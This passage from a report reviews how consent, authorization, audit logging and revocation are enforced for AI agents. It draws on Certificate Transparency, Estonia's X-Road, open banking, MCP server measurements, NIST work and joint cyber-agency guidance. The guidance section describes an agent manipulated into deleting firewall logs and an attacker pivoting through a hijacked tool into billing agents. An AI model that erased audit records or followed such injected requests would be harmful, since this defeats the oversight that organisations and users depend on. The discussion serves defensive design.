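R4 has the weakest support of the requirements, since only two families, information-flow controls and provenance tokens, cover it, and only partly. According to Surapani and colleagues, it is also the hardest to verify formally, whereas a program can check narrowing and complete mediation on a simplified model of the workflow.

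Most of the evidence about agents comes from single organisations. OAuth has long connected different companies' websites, but the evidence for using it with agents doesn't cover connections between organisations. A travel assistant that deals with a railway, a bank and an outside payment helper is therefore an example of the least tested kind of use.

These ratings describe the 89 sources in the review. A rating of "none" means that those sources described no such mechanism, though an undocumented product may have one. Two of the researchers rated the 70 combinations separately and initially disagreed on nine.

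A buyer doesn't need to give all seven equal weight. Surapani and colleagues put attribution, enforcement and audit first for one organisation with a single agent and a fixed set of tools.

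## Where these mechanisms are in use

Software was enforcing consent, withdrawal of consent and public logging long before language-model agents existed, and agent systems have a much shorter record of doing so. Some of the older systems serve millions of people, including people who deal with companies that would rather not comply.

### Certificate Transparency

A website proves its identity to a browser with a certificate, in which a company called a certificate authority vouches that a key belongs to the site's web address. In 2011 attackers broke into the Dutch authority DigiNotar and issued certificates for google.com, which someone used to spy on people in Iran. Google had no list of certificates issued in its name, so it couldn't see the false ones.

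Certificate Transparency records website certificates in public, tamper-evident logs. Google, Cloudflare, Let's Encrypt and a few other organisations run the logs, which together contain billions of certificates. A certificate authority submits each new certificate to several logs, and each log returns a signed promise to publish it, usually within 24 hours. Chrome rejects certificates issued after April 2018 that lack these promises. Apple introduced a similar rule later that year, and Firefox followed on desktop computers in 2025.

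Browser makers, not governments, impose these rules. The rules work because browsers show visitors a warning instead of the page when a site's certificate has not been logged, so a certificate authority that skips the logs cannot sell certificates that work in those browsers. The logs have also exposed misconduct. In 2015 Google found that Symantec, then one of the largest authorities, had issued certificates for google.com without permission. After further problems emerged, Chrome stopped trusting Symantec's old certificates in 2018.

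However, browsers check only that a certificate has been submitted to the logs, so the website's owner has to notice a false one. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian certificate authority Fina issued twelve certificates for Cloudflare's address 1.1.1.1 without the company's permission. They were in the public logs, but Cloudflare learned of them only in September 2025 and acknowledged that its monitoring had failed. Cloudflare runs one of the logs, so an ordinary user is unlikely to do better at monitoring an agent's log. An app that alerts the user to unexpected entries may matter as much as the proofs.

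In *Certificate Transparency in the Wild* (2019), Bingyu Li and colleagues tested services that search the logs on behalf of website owners and found that none could guarantee a complete list of the certificates for a given address.

### Estonia's data exchange

Estonian agencies exchange data through X-Road, which the state's Information System Authority runs. It carries more than a billion requests a year in a country of about 1.4 million people. Each member's gateway, called a security server, signs, timestamps and records every message. The agency that holds the data decides which other members can request it, and its server refuses requests from the rest.

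Estonia's data tracker lets people log in to the state portal and see which institutions looked up their data and when. Software can't distinguish a police officer's search for a suspect from a search for a neighbour, so it allows both, but the neighbour can use the record to make a complaint. Estonia's data protection authority has fined officials for looking people up out of curiosity.

The tracker covers only databases whose operators have connected it, and the law lets some investigations stay hidden. X-Road refuses requests from unauthorised members, but it still carries data from agencies that haven't connected the tracker. That makes the tracker weaker than Certificate Transparency, where a missing log entry stops the certificate from working.

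### Consent and withdrawal in banking

Open banking lets people give an app access to their bank account without sharing their password. Users do something similar when they connect an agent to a calendar, though access to a bank account puts more money at risk.

| System | What software enforces | What rests on law or contract |
|---|---|---|
| Open banking, United Kingdom | The bank answers only registered apps, and stops when the customer cuts one off | What the app does with data it has already copied |
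| Consumer Data Right, Australia | The same, and the bank and the app notify each other of a withdrawal | Deleting or anonymising the data afterwards |
| Account Aggregator network, India | The bank releases data only under a signed consent that lists the data and an expiry date | Using the data only for the stated purpose, and deleting it on time |

In the United Kingdom, the competition authority ordered the nine largest banks to build and pay for the open banking system, which started in January 2018. Open Banking Limited, which runs the shared standards, counted 15 million users in July 2025, though someone who uses two apps may be counted twice. An app needs authorisation from the Financial Conduct Authority, and its certificate identifies it to the bank. Customers can withdraw permission in the app or cut off the app at their bank. The second route is more important because it works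 even if the app ignores the customer.

Permissions can also expire too soon, as they did in Britain. Customers had to log in to their bank every 90 days to keep an app connected, and many connections lapsed even though people still wanted them. In 2022 the FCA let apps ask for the confirmation themselves. This is more convenient, but it moved the check from the bank to the app, which benefits when the permission continues.

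Australia's system opened in July 2020 with stronger formal rules. The government accredits the companies that receive data, and an ordinary customer's consent lasts at most a year. But a 2024 review by the consultancy Accenture found that only 0.31% of bank customers were actively sharing data at the end of 2023, although banks had spent about A$1.5 billion on the system. The Australian Banking Association commissioned the review and its members paid those costs, so they had an interest in a negative finding, but that interest probably doesn't explain such a low figure.

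One likely reason is that Australian companies could still ask customers for their bank passwords and log in as them, a practice called screen scraping. Companies that found the official route too demanding could do this instead, and a bank that can't tell an app from its customer can't refuse the app. British rules have required apps to identify themselves to the bank since 2020, which makes screen scraping much harder. The comparison is imperfect, though, because people in Britain could also use open banking to make payments, while the Australian system only shared data.

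India separates the company that manages consent from those that supply and use the data. An account aggregator, licensed by the Reserve Bank of India, obtains the customer's consent and passes it to the bank. The consent lists the accounts, the purpose, how often the recipient may fetch data and how long it may keep them. The bank encrypts the data for the recipient, so the aggregator can't read what it forwards. India's finance ministry reported that over 112 million users had linked accounts by September 2025, four years after the launch.

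This is probably the closest existing model for a grant that a program can check, and it works at national scale. Two weaknesses would carry over to agents. No software makes a lender delete its copy of the data when the agreed period ends. A borrower who needs a loan would also find it hard to refuse the lender's request for data, however precise the consent form is.

### The Model Context Protocol

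The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has spread quickly. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that the protocol's developer kits get more than 400 million downloads a month and that millions of people a day use the more than 950 tool servers in Anthropic's directory. Computers often download such kits automatically, so the download count is a poor guide to the number of users.

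Tools that directly change something outside the agent rose from 27% to 65% of tool use between November 2024 and February 2026, according to Stein's analysis of 177,436 published tools, which *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) cites.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the current version of the rules, still leaves authorization optional. A tool server protected by OAuth must check that each token was issued for that server, and must not accept or pass on any other. This prevents a badly written calendar server from using the user's calendar token to get into the mailbox.

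The rules do less to keep permissions narrow. An agent's software should request only the scopes it needs, but if the server doesn't specify them, the software requests every scope the server lists as supported. When a later task needs more access, the software should request a new token that covers both the old scopes and the new ones. If a travel assistant once needed to edit the calendar, its next token would normally include that permission, even if the assistant now needs only read access.

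Independent measurements show that many servers don't use even these basic protections. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, found 7,973 live servers through search engines for internet-connected devices:

| Protection | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Fixed token or key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

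Most of the unprotected servers examined more closely were tests or demonstrations without sensitive data. But one was a company's internal customer database that anyone could query. It held over 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses.

The researchers then tested 119 of the OAuth servers, about 5% of them, and found at least one flaw in every one, 325 in all. Many of the flaws could let an attacker take over a user's account. The most common kind, which affected 96.6% of the tested servers, was in how unknown client programs register themselves automatically. The researchers tested only servers with automatic registration, and had to leave out 316 that were behind strict corporate access controls and may well have been safer. This is good evidence that flaws are common among servers open to any client, but it doesn't show that every OAuth server has one.

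*Exposed by Design* (2026) found that 380 of 414 servers (91.8%) had no OAuth. The comparable share in the larger sample is about 70%, which includes servers that use fixed tokens instead of OAuth. The two teams chose their servers differently, so the gap doesn't show a trend. The smaller study also found 687 tools that appeared to run system commands without requiring a password or token.

Even on an MCP server with a proper login, a tool may skip the authorization check. *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026) found that these servers often scatter their checks across the code, with some inside individual tools and others covering only certain groups of tools. A tool that skips the check violates complete mediation, Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 principle that every access must be checked for authorization.

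No party enforces authorization in the protocol the way browsers enforce security requirements on websites. An unprotected server still works with ordinary agent software, so its owner loses nothing by leaving it open. The companies behind the big assistants could change that by refusing to connect to servers without authorization or to list them in their directories. Exclusion from a directory that millions of people use each day would put considerable pressure on server owners.

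### Products that employers control

Large cloud providers now sell many of the mechanisms a charter would need. Amazon's Bedrock AgentCore includes a gateway that checks tool calls against rules written in Cedar, the language used for the train journey. Administrators can also run the rules in a mode that only records what they would have blocked. This is useful for testing new rules, but a buyer should ask which mode is on.

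Microsoft's Entra Agent ID gives agents their own entries in a company's directory, alongside those of its employees. Each agent can have a human sponsor who is responsible for it, and administrators can restrict its access or disable it. Because agents have their own entries, the records show when an agent acted instead of showing only the employee's name.

Both products let a company's administrators decide what to refuse an agent, but the employee whose mail the agent reads may have no say. For example, Anthropic describes a feature that lets an administrator authorize a connection once for the whole organisation, after which employees get it automatically at their first login. An employer has good reasons to want this, because the data usually belong to the company and central control prevents staff from connecting random tools. But the employee hasn't authorized the connection and may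 not be able to revoke it.

One way to tell whether a product gives control to an employer or a user is to check who can revoke a permission and who can read the log. If only the administrator can do either, the product may provide excellent security but still not deliver what a user-rights charter promises. It could serve users if each of them could set tighter limits than the company's and see every log entry about their own data.

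The cloud companies' documentation describes what administrators can configure, but it is not evidence that they configure it well or that the controls withstand attacks.

### Payments

Consumers are most likely to encounter a software limit on an agent when it makes payments. OpenAI and the payment company Stripe launched purchases inside ChatGPT in September 2025, starting with American sellers on Etsy. The user confirmed each purchase, and Stripe then issued a payment token that worked for only one seller, up to a maximum amount and for a limited time. A manipulated agent couldn't use that token to pay another seller, because Stripe would refuse the charge.

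This resembles the narrow permission tokens described earlier, but it isn't a mandate signed by the user, so resolving a dispute still depends on the companies' own records, the card rules and consumer law.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which does use signed mandates, had more than 60 supporting organisations when Google announced it in the same month. The list of supporters is evidence of interest but not of use, since it doesn't show how many purchases have gone through with a mandate, how many of those mandates carried a user's own key, or whether a bank has ever settled a complaint with one. That information would be much more useful to people drafting a charter than further endorsements.

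### Tools on the user's side

Permission Slip, from Consumer Reports, is one of the few services that work for the user against a company. California's privacy law lets people appoint an authorized agent to tell companies to delete their data or stop selling it, and Permission Slip sends these requests for its users. The company is legally required to respond, but it deletes the data on its own servers, and neither the app nor the user can check that the deletion is complete.

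California has since added a stronger tool for dealing with data brokers, the companies that trade in personal data. Residents can use a state website to send a single deletion request to every registered broker. Since August 2026, brokers have had to collect these requests at least every 45 days, and they face a fine of $200 a day for each request they fail to honour. The software delivers one withdrawal to hundreds of companies, just as a user's withdrawal must reach every agent in a chain, and the fine gives the companies a reason to act on it.

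Consumer Reports and Stanford's Digital Economy Lab want to build agents that are loyal to their users. The plans in Consumer Reports' *Loyal Agents* include prototypes of agents authorized by consumers and tests of loyalty, such as Greenwood's. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Loyal Agents* adds a public rating service for agents, a practical proposal for authority that users can revoke, and a trial server for the Human Context Protocol. This protocol would connect assistants to a separate store of the user's context and preferences, so that users needn't leave everything an assistant has learned about them with its provider.

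The project has attracted the companies it would need. According to Consumer Reports' *Building Trusted AI Agents for Consumers*, its second workshop included people from Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI, Salesforce, SAP and Visa, and one group committed to developing basic building blocks for authorization. The work so far consists of plans, prototypes and tests, and it provides no evidence of how a loyal agent would perform in a real market, where sellers can pay for disloyalty.

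### Advice from the cyber agencies

Governments have mostly addressed the organisations that deploy agents. Six cyber security agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States published joint guidance on 1 May 2026, according to NCSC-NZ's *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* (2026). The full text, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them broad access.

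Many of its recommendations match the mechanisms in a charter:

- A central decision component should check identity and authorization for every request.
- Agents shouldn't be able to change their own privileges, and any delegation needs an expiry time and a recorded chain of grants.
- Agents should have no write access to logs, and a person should review any request to delete records.
- The system's designers or operators should decide which actions need human approval, instead of leaving that to the agent.

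The guidance illustrates the point about logs with an agent that installs software updates and has broad permission to change files. A malicious insider asks it to apply a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs," and the agent does both because its permissions allow it.

In another scenario, a company gives a customer-support agent broad access at startup and doesn't check it again. An attacker who takes over a scheduling tool can use the stored approvals to reach account functions and then move on to the agents that handle billing and refunds. If the company checked each request, it would have a chance to refuse the attacker's.

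The agencies' suggestion to have a second agent check new tasks against policy is one of their weaker ones, because the same trick may work on both agents. They present it as one layer among several, which seems right.

The guidance is voluntary, and no agency checks whether companies follow it. It also protects the organisation. It relies on the operator to protect users, whom it also treats as people who might manipulate an agent, so it does little to help a user whose operator quietly widens the agent's scope.

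### The NIST project

NIST started with employers too. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) proposed a project to show how existing standards, including OAuth and MCP, can work for agents in commercial products. It also asked for comments on several unsolved problems, such as how to set least privilege when nobody can predict what an agent will need, and how to treat data that become more sensitive when an agent combines them.

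The proposal limited the first stage to agents inside organisations, where their actions are easier to see and control. It excluded outside agents from untrusted sources and left public-facing and individual agents for possible later work. A personal travel assistant dealing with an unfamiliar railway would have fallen outside the first stage.

*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports more than 600 formal responses. In August, NIST's *Back to the Future* drew on them to explain why consumer agents are harder to secure. People give agents their passwords, so a shop or bank can't distinguish the agent from the customer. According to the post, this will probably continue unless the secure method is also the easy one. Australia's experience with bank passwords supports that view.

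*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) followed on 27 October with principles for building such systems, ten in all according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. Agents should have their own identities, traceable to whoever launched them, and their access should be minimal, temporary and revocable. An agent's permissions should be separate from its decisions about what to try. Each agent should also leave a tamper-evident record that it can't alter, though a charter would also need a record that the operator can't alter unnoticed.

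The project now plans demonstrations for consumers as well as companies. Biometric Update adds that, by NIST's own account, current standards and technology don't yet fully meet every principle. The project's page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still lists it as collecting comments. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that US federal agencies now have to use for AI.)

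The final result will be a practice guide with example systems built from commercial products. The guide will be voluntary, so a company that ignores it will lose nothing unless a customer or regulator refuses to deal with the company or another company's software blocks it. The Warner bill, if it passes, would create some of that pressure through the FTC.
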